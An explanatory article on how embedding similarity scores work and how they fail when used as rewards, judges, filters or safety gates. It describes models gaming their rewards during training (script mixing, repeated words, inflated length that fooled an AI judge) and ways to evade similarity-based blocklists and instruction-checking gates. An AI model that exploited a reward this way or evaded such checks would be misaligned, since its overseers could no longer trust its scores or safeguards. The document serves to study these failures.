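# Embedding similarity scores as optimization targets and how they are gamed

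## Similarity scores and the jobs they are given

An encoder, also called an embedding model, is a neural network that turns a text or an image into an embedding, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They then use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as a measure of how much meaning the texts share. A similarity score is any score of shared meaning computed from embeddings, and cosine similarity is the most common one.

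Search engines rank documents by embedding similarity scores. Researchers use the scores to grade translations and captions, to reward language models during training, and to keep duplicate or unwanted text out of a collection. The scores take little compute, and nobody has to read the texts. But each use also creates pressure toward particular scores, whether from a training run that optimizes for them or a person who wants a page to rank first. A score that agrees well with human judgment on ordinary sentences may stop agreeing with it under that pressure, as Goodhart's law warns (a measure that people aim at tends to stop measuring).

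### The cosine

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, because the extra length cancels. Many systems therefore scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have many more dimensions. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders with between 384 and 4,096 dimensions.

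### What training puts into the score

The formula contains nothing about meaning, so meaning has to come from the encoder's training. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the cosines of sentence vectors from BERT, a widely used language model, with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. With BERT's standard summary vector, the average rank correlation was 29 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaging all of BERT's output vectors raised it to 55, still below an older method that averages fixed word vectors. Fine-tuning the model on labelled sentence pairs raised it to 75.

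The motive for giving each sentence its own embedding was speed. The original BERT processes two sentences together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, it takes about five seconds. This speed explains much of why cosine similarity is popular in systems that compare one text with millions.

Current encoders mostly learn by contrastive training. The developer collects pairs that count as matching, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart. In the usual loss function, InfoNCE, the penalty for a text q with the matching text d⁺ is

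−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine, and the sum runs over the match and a set of non-matching texts, called negatives. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the match's score rises further above the negatives' scores.

Most negatives take no extra work to collect. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that in a batch of B pairs, the B − 1 documents that belong to other queries can serve as negatives for each query. Most of these are easy to tell from the match, and easy negatives teach the encoder little. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) therefore argues for "hard" negatives, which look relevant but are not. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Alibaba trained on both kinds. Their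 loss ignores any in-batch text that scores more than 0.1 above the labelled match, because it is quite likely an unlabelled match.

The score therefore tracks whatever the training pairs treat as a match, which need not be sameness of meaning. Reimers and Gurevych trained one of their models on Wikipedia sentences, counting two sentences as a match if they came from the same section of an article. Under this rule, a sentence about a broadcaster joining a BBC drama company in 1988 matches one about press attention in 2012, but not one about the same person's golf. This is closer to matching by topic. The loss also compares scores only among training texts. It has no term for strings that no one would write, which an optimizer is free to produce.

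Physical measurements are a good test of what an encoder has learned because they have one correct notion of distance. Opitz and Michail tested how often encoders rate a quantity as more similar to the nearer of two others. For example, 2 meters should score higher with 2.5 meters than with 7. The 24 encoders were right 68% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%, and the best reached 75%. In the two encoders they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" scores closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The similarity followed the spelling of the numbers more than their size. Refitting the score with a weight for each dimension helped only a little, so the cosine formula is probably not the main cause of the errors. Measurements are a narrow test, and a hard one for a model that learns from text, but the encoders tested include some of the most downloaded.

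### Why the number needs a baseline

Some encoders give two unrelated texts a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the Hugging Face user thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, one encoder gives "armadillo" and "read" a cosine of 0.79, and a random string of letters and the word "here" 0.82. The developer attributes the high scores to the temperature of 0.01 in the training loss. The model card, Hugging Face's *E5-large*, gives the same reason for the model's cosines lying between about 0.7 and 1.0.

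For example, suppose the match scores 0.80 and a negative scores 0.75. At a temperature of 0.01, the match outweighs the negative by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and that negative adds almost nothing to the loss. Training therefore does little to push the unrelated text's score down to 0. At a temperature of 1, even the widest possible gap, from −1 to 1, would give a factor of only e², about 7.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on a standard set of sentence pairs with human ratings. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well (rank correlations with the ratings of 0.81 to 0.86), but their raw cosine values differed widely. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder,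 while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that high. Tacheny attributes the differences to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions.

Unrelated texts can score well above zero. This is harmless in a search engine, where only the order of results matters, but a system with a cut-off needs to account for that baseline. It can compute the average score b of random, unrelated pairs and report (s − b)/(1 − b) instead of the raw score s. With a baseline of 0.7, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.33. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each encoder and reports a 1.73-fold spread between encoders. Tacheny fits an increasing curve from each encoder's cosines to human ratings. All of these methods make scores easier to interpret, but a strictly increasing rescaling never changes which text scores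 highest, so an optimizer searching for the maximum will find the same text with or without it.

### Four kinds of score

The sentence-level cosine, with one vector for each text, is the simplest case. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for grading generated text, works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The encoder produces a vector for every token in the output and in the reference, the text with which the output is compared. Each vector also reflects the surrounding words. The calculation then has three steps:

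1. Recall: for each token of the reference, find the most similar token of the output by cosine, and average these best cosines.
2. Precision: do the same from the other side, looking for the best match in the reference for each token of the output.
3. F1: combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

An output that omits half of the reference can still have high precision, but its recall drops. BERTScore handles paraphrase better than counting shared word sequences does. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", the older metric BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". But BERTScore matches tokens greedily, so it may match several tokens to the same one.

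CLIPScore measures how well a caption matches an image, without needing a reference caption. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021). It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for images, one for text) trained contrastively on 400 million captioned images. The score is 2.5 × max(cos, 0). The raw cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range, so a cosine of 0.3, which would be very low for E5, becomes 0.75. When Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time and was wrong on about one pair in eight, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

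Learned metrics are a different sort of thing. They use an encoder too, but they learn from human ratings to predict a rating, and what comes out is generally not a cosine. In Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, BERT reads the output and the reference together, and a final layer turns its summary vector into a predicted score. COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, embeds the source sentence, the translation and the reference separately, takes products and differences of these embeddings, and feeds them to a small network that predicts the rating. (A second version of COMET computes its score from distances between embeddings and is a nearer relative of the cosine.)

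Training a metric on human ratings does not guarantee a better metric. In *Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?*, Agrawal, Farajian and colleagues (2024) compared metrics with expert judgments of translated customer-support chats. For translations out of English, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.63 for a 2022 version of COMET, 0.55 for BERTScore, 0.50 for BLEU and 0.37 for BLEURT. For translations into English, BLEURT did better than both BERTScore and BLEU.

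Much of the research on gaming text metrics concerns the learned metrics BLEURT and COMET, so it applies only indirectly to cosine scores. A translation system with an undeservedly high COMET score may be exploiting a weakness in COMET's prediction network, a component that plain cosine similarity doesn't have. Cosine similarity may also have weaknesses of its own, since training on human ratings may lead a learned metric to penalize errors that cosine similarity misses.

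### Reward, judge and filter

When a similarity score is used as a reward, training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model in Tibetan this way. The model writes eight candidates for each prompt, and an encoder with fixed weights embeds each candidate and a reference text. The reward is zero up to a set cosine similarity and rises linearly to 1 above it. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then raises the probability of candidates that scored better than the rest of their group. Because the encoder covers several languages, a candidate that mixes languages might score well, so the researchers added a second reward for staying in one script to prevent this kind of reward hacking. *Open-UniMo* (2026)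 applies the same training method to a model that describes human movements in words, and rewards captions that CLIP's text encoder places close to a reference caption. When an output is continuous, as an image is, training can also use the score as a loss and follow its gradient directly.

A similarity score used as a judge rates outputs that already exist. Hessel and colleagues used CLIPScore to grade the 12 systems from a 2015 captioning contest, and its ranking correlated at about 0.6 with two measures based on human assessment. *COMPASS* (2026), a framework of AI agents for compliance and ethics, lists BERTScore among its evaluation metrics. Judging alone doesn't change the systems, but a developer who keeps whichever version scored highest is using the score for selection.

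A filter accepts or rejects a text depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The Qwen3 team generated about 150 million text pairs for the first stage of training its encoders. For the second stage, the team sampled from these pairs and kept those with a cosine above 0.7, about 12 million in all. Other filters compare new texts with stored ones. A semantic cache reuses an old answer if a new question is close enough to an earlier one, a deduplicator drops texts that are too close to ones already in the collection, and a blocklist rejects texts that are too close to a known bad example.

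### Pushing the score up or down

Similarity scores can be wrong in two ways. In a collision, two texts with different meanings get a high score; "2.5 meters" and "7.5 meters" are a mild example. In an evasion, two texts get a low score even though they mean the same thing. Opitz and Michail also found natural examples of this, such as one of the Qwen3 encoders giving "nine liters" a comparatively low similarity to "9 liters". Which error an optimizer searches for depends on what a high score does in the system.

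| Use | Effect of a high score | Gamed by pushing the score | Error exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or judge | The output wins | Up | Collision |
| Search ranking | The text appears near the top | Up | Collision |
| Semantic cache | The user gets a stored answer | Up | Collision |
| Blocklist | The system rejects the text | Down | Evasion |
| Deduplicator | The system drops the text as a copy | Down | Evasion |

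Lowering a similarity score to evade a blocklist is less demanding than raising one to top a search ranking. A writer can evade a blocklist with a single rewording that keeps the meaning and scores below the threshold, whereas a text tops a ranking only if it outscores every honest competitor for that query.

How hard either is also depends on access to the encoder. With white-box access, the optimizer can read the encoder's weights and compute gradients, which show how changing the input would change the score. With query access, it can only submit texts and read the embeddings or scores that come back. Transfer means that a text optimized against one encoder also works against another, so an attacker who cannot reach the target may optimize against a substitute. White-box access can be easy to get. Alibaba publishes the Qwen3 encoders for anyone to download, so an attacker who learns that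 a service runs one of them has its weights too. The Tibetan training run used only its encoder's scores, which amounts to query access.

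## The view that similarity is a good enough target

Researchers who train language models on similarity scores don't need the scores to be perfect. Training requires a numerical reward, and they argue that for translations, headlines and explanations, the alternatives are cruder or much more expensive.

### The practical case

A simple program can often check whether a model's answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right, but no such program can check whether a headline is good or an explanation is clear. For these tasks, developers often have a reference text and can reward outputs for being close to it.

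The simplest way to measure closeness is to count shared words, as BLEU does, but BLEU handles paraphrase poorly and can score a wrong translation above a correct one. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "All that stuff sure does take a toll". BLEU gave 26 points out of 100 to "None of this takes a toll", which means the opposite, and only 19 to "All of this is certain to take its toll". Cosine similarity gave 77 to the correct translation and 55 to the wrong one.

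Wieting and colleagues then trained translation models on similarity scores and on BLEU. Human raters gave the similarity-trained models the highest average rating in three of four languages. For German, the average was 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 0.85 for the BLEU-trained models. One likely reason is that similarity makes finer distinctions, since a model learns nothing from comparing two candidates with equal scores. Two candidate translations of the same sentence got different similarity scores 99.0% of the time, but different BLEU scores only 85.1% of the time. BERTScore has also been fairly stable as a training target for translation.

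Similarity scores can also correlate well with human judgments on other tasks. *SemScore* (Aynetdinov, 2024) compared eight metrics on the outputs of 12 language models, and embedding similarity to a reference answer correlated most strongly with human evaluation.

Reinforcement learning needs so many scores that the computation behind each one matters. The Tibetan translation run used about 90,000 prompts with eight outputs each, or about 720,000 scores in one pass through the data. An encoder produces each embedding in a single pass of a small network, while a language model acting as judge usually generates its verdict token by token. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025), which used an encoder with 600 million parameters, estimates that the encoder takes orders of magnitude less computation.

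Embedding similarity's claimed advantage over word overlap is less certain than its saving over a judge. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references from other language models, BLEU scored the users' choice higher 74.2% of the time, a few points below large reward models (models trained to predict human preferences). Always picking the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%. Training on BERTScore also worked about as well as training on BLEU. An embedding reward therefore probably helps most when there is only one reference and good answers vary widely in wording. With several strong references, word overlap may work as well and cost even less.

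### How GRPO uses the score

Most of the recent work uses GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt.
2. The reward function gives them the scores r₁, …, r_G.
3. Each output gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Training makes the tokens of outputs with positive advantages more likely, and those of outputs with negative advantages less likely.

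For example, rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory for that network by comparing outputs with each other.

Two terms in the objective keep the updates small. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the output. Training maximizes the average over tokens of

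min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β·KL

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good output has become 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a group with cosines between 0.80 and 0.81 can produce advantages as large as a group with cosines between 0.3 and 0.9. An encoder's high baseline is therefore harmless here, but if the small differences between outputs are mostly noise, GRPO amplifies the noise.

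### The Tibetan runs

The Tibetan study by Zhang and colleagues is the fullest recent test of a plain cosine reward. They wanted to teach Tibetan to Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, without damaging its Chinese. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples for two epochs (passes through the data), so that it could write passable Tibetan. They then trained it with GRPO for one epoch, on about 90,000 examples for translation between Tibetan and Chinese, or about 15,000 for writing Tibetan headlines. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

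For an output y and a reference y*, the similarity reward depends on the cosine s of their embeddings:

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after its initial supervised training, so outputs that score at or below it receive no reward. If τ were 0.6, an output with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.5.

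The reward also needs the script check because the encoder learned to place Tibetan sentences close to their Chinese translations. R_lang is 1 for a consistent output and 0 for a mixed one, and the total reward is 1.5·R_sim + 1.0·R_lang. Zhang and colleagues call the check a hard constraint, but the formula only adds it to the similarity term. A mixed output can still get a higher total reward than a consistent one if its R_sim, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher by more than 2/3.

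When the reward combined BLEU and similarity, the trained model's average similarity to the references was 0.62 with the check and 0.23 without it. Without the check, the model also often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. That run looks more like a breakdown than a successful exploit, because exploiting the cosine should have raised similarity.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on all the data with ordinary supervised learning. They measured how much each model had forgotten with CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension benchmark, and used GPT-5.2 to compare the outputs.

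| | Translation, supervised | Translation, GRPO | Headlines, supervised | Headlines, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with reference (BLEU or ROUGE-L) | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Embedding similarity to reference | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| CMRC average | 41.82 | 46.97 | 44.20 | 45.10 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |

The two main gains belong to different models. The translation model kept more of its Chinese, scoring 5.15 points higher on CMRC, but GPT-5.2 preferred the supervised model's translations by a wide margin. The headline model won on quality, with a win rate 16.1 percentage points higher, but was less than one point ahead on CMRC.

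Supervised learning also reached a higher embedding similarity than GRPO on both tasks, although only GRPO used similarity as its reward. For translation, GRPO raised similarity from 0.559 to 0.716, compared with 0.828 for the supervised model, so the reward held up under fairly light optimization.

It is also unclear how much of the reduced forgetting comes from the cosine reward. The GRPO runs used a learning rate forty times smaller than the supervised runs, and GRPO itself limits each update. A run with BLEU as the reward could have separated these explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained one but compared it with the cosine run only on embedding similarity (0.64 for BLEU, 0.72 for cosine), a measure that favors the model trained on it.

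A follow-up with some of the same authors gives the cosine better support. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Thai titles for Chinese news. Their main reward came from a reranker, a language model that reads two texts together and estimates whether one is relevant to the other. When they added only a language check to this reward, outputs grew to an average of 867 characters, while the references averaged 162. A cosine reward from a Qwen3 encoder led to much shorter outputs, because adding text does not necessarily bring an embedding closer to a fixed target. But it was also a weaker training signal. Its scores clustered between 55 and 70 out of 100, and it separated good titles from bad ones less clearly than the reranker did.

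### Explanations and long answers

Pappone and colleagues trained a model to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam. They started with an Italian version of an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained it further on textbooks and worked answers, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six outputs per prompt. The similarity reward was

R_sim = 4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average explanation)]

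The second cosine compares the output with the average embedding of a set of texts from the data. Because this term depends on the output, subtracting it can change which output scores highest, whereas subtracting a fixed baseline would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. An explanation that resembles all the others loses points. The model also earned rewards for choosing the right answer, using the required tags and including a reasoning section.

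Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on similarity reached 1554.4, against 1507.1 for the model trained on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, and 1466.8 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, the similarity model would win about 57% of comparisons with the ROUGE model and 62% with the baseline. Adding ROUGE to the similarity reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542.3. Using a language model as the source of reward took more compute but gave only 1480.6, with more variation between runs. Accuracy on reasoning questions was practically the same (about 58%) with all three rewards, so the gain was in how the judges rated the explanations.

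For longer answers, the evidence favors a learned metric over plain similarity. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT on 19,000 rated answers. This 150-million-parameter network takes a reference and an output together and predicts a human quality rating. They then used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 on everyday questions and writing instructions, with PrefBERT, BERTScore, ROUGE-L or a three-billion-parameter reward model as the reward.

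GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. The larger Qwen model, with three billion parameters, scored 3.59 before training, 3.98 after training on PrefBERT and 3.49 after training on BERTScore. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion, rose from 3.21 to 3.74 with PrefBERT but fell to 2.47 with BERTScore. When four of the authors rated answers without knowing which model wrote them, the larger PrefBERT-trained model averaged 3.36, the BERTScore-trained one 3.23 and the untrained one 3.21. A small encoder can therefore provide a useful reward for long answers, but in this experiment it had to learn from human ratings first. Rewarding embedding similarity to a reference gave the larger model almost no benefit and, by GPT-4's ratings, made the smaller one much worse.

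### What the successful runs have in common

| Training run | Starting model | Training on the score | Other rewards or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (2019) | Fully trained translation model | 10 epochs, then a few at falling learning rates | Length penalty, ordinary translation loss |
| Tibetan | Fine-tuned on 5,000 examples | 1 epoch | Script check |
| Italian exam explanations | Trained on textbooks and worked answers | 1,000 steps | Correct answer, tags, reasoning section |
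| Long answers with PrefBERT | Model already trained to follow instructions | 1 epoch | None in the reward |

All of these models could do the task to some extent before they were trained on the reward, and this seems to be close to a requirement. In the 2019 translation work, Turkish had the weakest starting model and was the only language where similarity training lowered human ratings, from 0.98 to 0.78, with many repeated phrases. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in models that answer questions about images. If the model knows too little about a field, none of its sampled answers is good enough to earn a useful reward. The paper's method gives the model the beginning of the correct answer early in training and gradually takes it away.

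Training was also short and stayed close to the starting model. GRPO's clipping and KL penalty help keep it close, and the 2019 study kept the ordinary translation loss in its training objective for a similar purpose.

Most of the runs also needed a rule to cover something that the similarity score missed. The cosine alone did not stop Wieting and colleagues' models from writing long sentences with repeated words. Their encoder averages one fixed vector per word piece, so a sentence written twice has the same embedding as the sentence written once. They therefore multiplied the similarity by a penalty for any difference in length from the reference. Yan and colleagues combine the cosine with checks for whether the answer and the reference imply or contradict each other and whether they name the same entities. A developer can add such a rule easily, but has to know which failure to guard against.

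### Who judged the results

Language models made most of the quality judgments, and they were the only judges of the Tibetan headlines and the Italian explanations. This is a problem because a language model can reward the same faults that training exploits. In the PrefBERT study, the larger Qwen model learned to write as much as possible when trained on a three-billion-parameter reward model. It averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the model trained on PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated it 3.99, the highest of any model trained in the study, but human raters gave it 2.55, well below their rating of the model before training. The exploited reward was a preference model, not a cosine similarity, but a language-model judge could miss an exploit of a similarity score in the same way.

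There is less evidence from human raters, and it is mixed. Wieting and colleagues had people rate 200 sentences per language and got good results in three of four languages. Li and colleagues found almost no improvement from BERTScore, and their raters were co-authors of the study. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also counts against BERTScore, though it had no human raters. It describes models that reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. Training them to prefer outputs with high BERTScores left the score nearly unchanged and slightly reduced how much of the original information they preserved. Training them with rewards from a language-model judge preserved more information, even though BERTScore went down.

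None of these studies deliberately searched for bad outputs with high similarity scores. Researchers noticed the mixed scripts and repeated words because ordinary training produced them, and Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could still be gamed in ways they did not foresee. GRPO offers some protection because it can only reinforce text that the model writes, and a short run keeps the model near the fluent text it started with. This protection weakens as training continues and the model moves further from that text, and it does not stop an attacker who can submit any string.

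## The view that any similarity score fails once it is optimized

The successful training runs were short and began with models that already wrote fluent text. On a more pessimistic view, they worked only because they stopped early. A similarity score tracks shared meaning on the kinds of text people normally write, but enough optimization will find texts where it doesn't. A better encoder makes these texts harder to find, but it will always have some errors to exploit.

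This view comes from AI safety research on proxies, measures that stand in for a goal, and most of that research doesn't mention embeddings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes typical outputs as fairly safe and warns that "optimizing too hard" leads away from them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that any inexact measure must diverge from the goal at the extremes. They divide Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The forms often occur together, but each has different implications for similarity scores.

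### Goodhart's law in four forms

Regressional Goodhart needs no strange texts. Suppose the score M is the true similarity G plus a random error X. Picking the text with the highest M then favors texts with a high G, but also texts with a lucky X. If G and X are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true similarity of a text that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_X²)

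where σ_G² and σ_X² are the variances of G and X. With equal variances, a text that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. A filter has the same problem. The text pairs that the Qwen3 team kept for scoring above 0.7 are probably less closely related, on average, than their scores suggest.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable, but it is the mildest, because in this model the highest-scoring text is still the best choice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm, and long tails make the strong form more likely. It is therefore important to know how often a similarity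 score is very high for a text with the wrong meaning.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Developers test encoders on ordinary sentences, so good test results are weak evidence of how the encoders will score random tokens or a sentence repeated ten times. The repeated words in Wieting and colleagues' translations were a mild case, and BLEURT gives high scores to "universal translations" against almost any reference. In extremal Goodhart, unlike in the regressional model, pushing the score up can make the text worse.

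Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal rise together in ordinary data, but raising the score directly does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be longer and better, so a reward model learns to favor length, and training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

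With embeddings, shared wording can play the same part as length. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied online platforms where people write opinions and vote on the opinions of others. They asked whether people prefer statements whose embeddings are close to that of their own statement. In their model, each embedding has a part S that carries the person's stance and a perpendicular part T that carries wording and style. For a person's own statement a, a statement p that the person prefers and a statement n that the person likes less, the difference between the two cosines is

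cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T)

For embeddings of length 1, the cosine gives both terms equal weight, so it can rank statements correctly just because people who agree tend to use similar words. On real votes, four encoders scored the preferred statement higher 58% to 65% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 875 statements. One reversed the stance but kept the vocabulary, and the other kept the stance in new words. The encoders scored the version that kept the stance higher only 6.3% to 48.3% of the time. Most of their apparent success on real votes therefore seems to have come from wording.

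In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal knows which score the system uses and deliberately exploits it. An advertiser, for example, can publish thousands of pages and let a search engine's ranking pick out the ones it overrates most. Such a person can use the same flaws in the score as any of the other forms, by submitting gibberish or copying the words of a query. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for models that actively manipulate their reward, and describes its own models as too weak to do so. But a model can learn to exploit a score without intending to, because GRPO reinforces any output that scores above the rest of its group.

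### The counting argument

There is a simple argument that collisions must exist. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens is 30,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁴⁸. Now divide the directions that an embedding can take into regions, each made up of directions within a cosine of 0.9 of its center. This corresponds to an angle θ of about 26 degrees, whose sine is 0.436. In d dimensions, the number of such regions is roughly

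(1/sin θ)^d

For d = 768, a common size, this gives about 10²⁷⁷ regions, so an average region holds about 10¹⁷¹ strings. If embeddings are concentrated in a narrow range of directions, many regions are empty and the others hold even more.

The result depends on text length and embedding size. With 4,096 dimensions there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ regions, far more than the number of 100-token strings, so the argument only works for texts of about 330 tokens or more.

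The counting argument also doesn't show that the colliding strings are readable. Suppose a writer has 20 sensible choices for each token. There are then 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, readable texts of 100 tokens, so almost every string in an average region is gibberish. The count is consistent with every readable text having its own region. Gibberish can still be a problem, for example if it receives a high reward in training. But a scammer gains little by getting it to the top of a search ranking, because it makes a poor advertisement.

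The argument also does not provide a way to find a collision. If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, hitting a chosen region with random strings would take about 10²⁷⁷ attempts. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn data into short codes, rely on this kind of difficulty. They have collisions, but nobody should be able to find one. An encoder is less well protected because it has to place similar texts close together, so an optimizer can change a few words, see whether the score rises, and continue from there. Semantic caches face the same conflict between placing similar texts close together and making collisions hard to find.

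### Changes of meaning that encoders barely register

Some collisions are both readable and easy to find. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check from an AI agent system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. One test changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into one to administer it, and the pair scored 0.9608, so the check raised no alarm. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, which all scored at least 0.832. Its scores were least useful for weakened obligations ("must" changed to "should") and altered quantities.

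Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested how a small encoder scores both kinds of change. For each source text, a language model wrote one copy with a single altered fact, such as beryllium instead of magnesium, and one faithful but wordier rewrite. The false copies had an average cosine of 0.99 with the source, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites, and the encoder scored the false copy higher in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the sources, which lowered their scores, but the false copies also led by 0.12 on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrite had grown least. Even after fine-tuning on examples of this kind, the encoder scored the faithful rewrite higher only 29.37% of the time.

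This matters for training as well as for safety checks. If a GRPO group contained one output like the false copies and one like the faithful rewrites, a cosine reward would make the model more likely to produce the false one.

Longer sentences can make the problem worse, since one changed word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two sentences of about 45 words on funding for Fulbright scholars, differing only in the added words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the scores of negated sentences with those of sentences that were only reworded. For some encoders the two sets overlapped almost completely, and the overlap grew with sentence length.

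The NevIR benchmark tests how well search systems handle negation. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one for each document. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ranking passes 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders alongside systems that read the query and the document together.

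| System | How it reads the texts | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Separately | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Separately | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Separately | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini, a language model | Together | 77.3% |

An encoder can score below chance because it gives the two documents nearly the same embedding. If one is slightly closer to the first query, it is usually closer to the second as well, and the encoder fails the item. Some encoders do better than others, so scores can improve, but GritLM-7B still failed more than half of the items.

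Swapping who did what to whom causes fewer errors. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) altered sentences by rule and compared each result with a true paraphrase of the original. Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 20.84% of role swaps (such as a tiger biting a snake instead of the reverse), 29.17% of negations and 30.96% of antonym replacements. These rates are much lower than Adeola's, partly because the paraphrases were of ordinary length.

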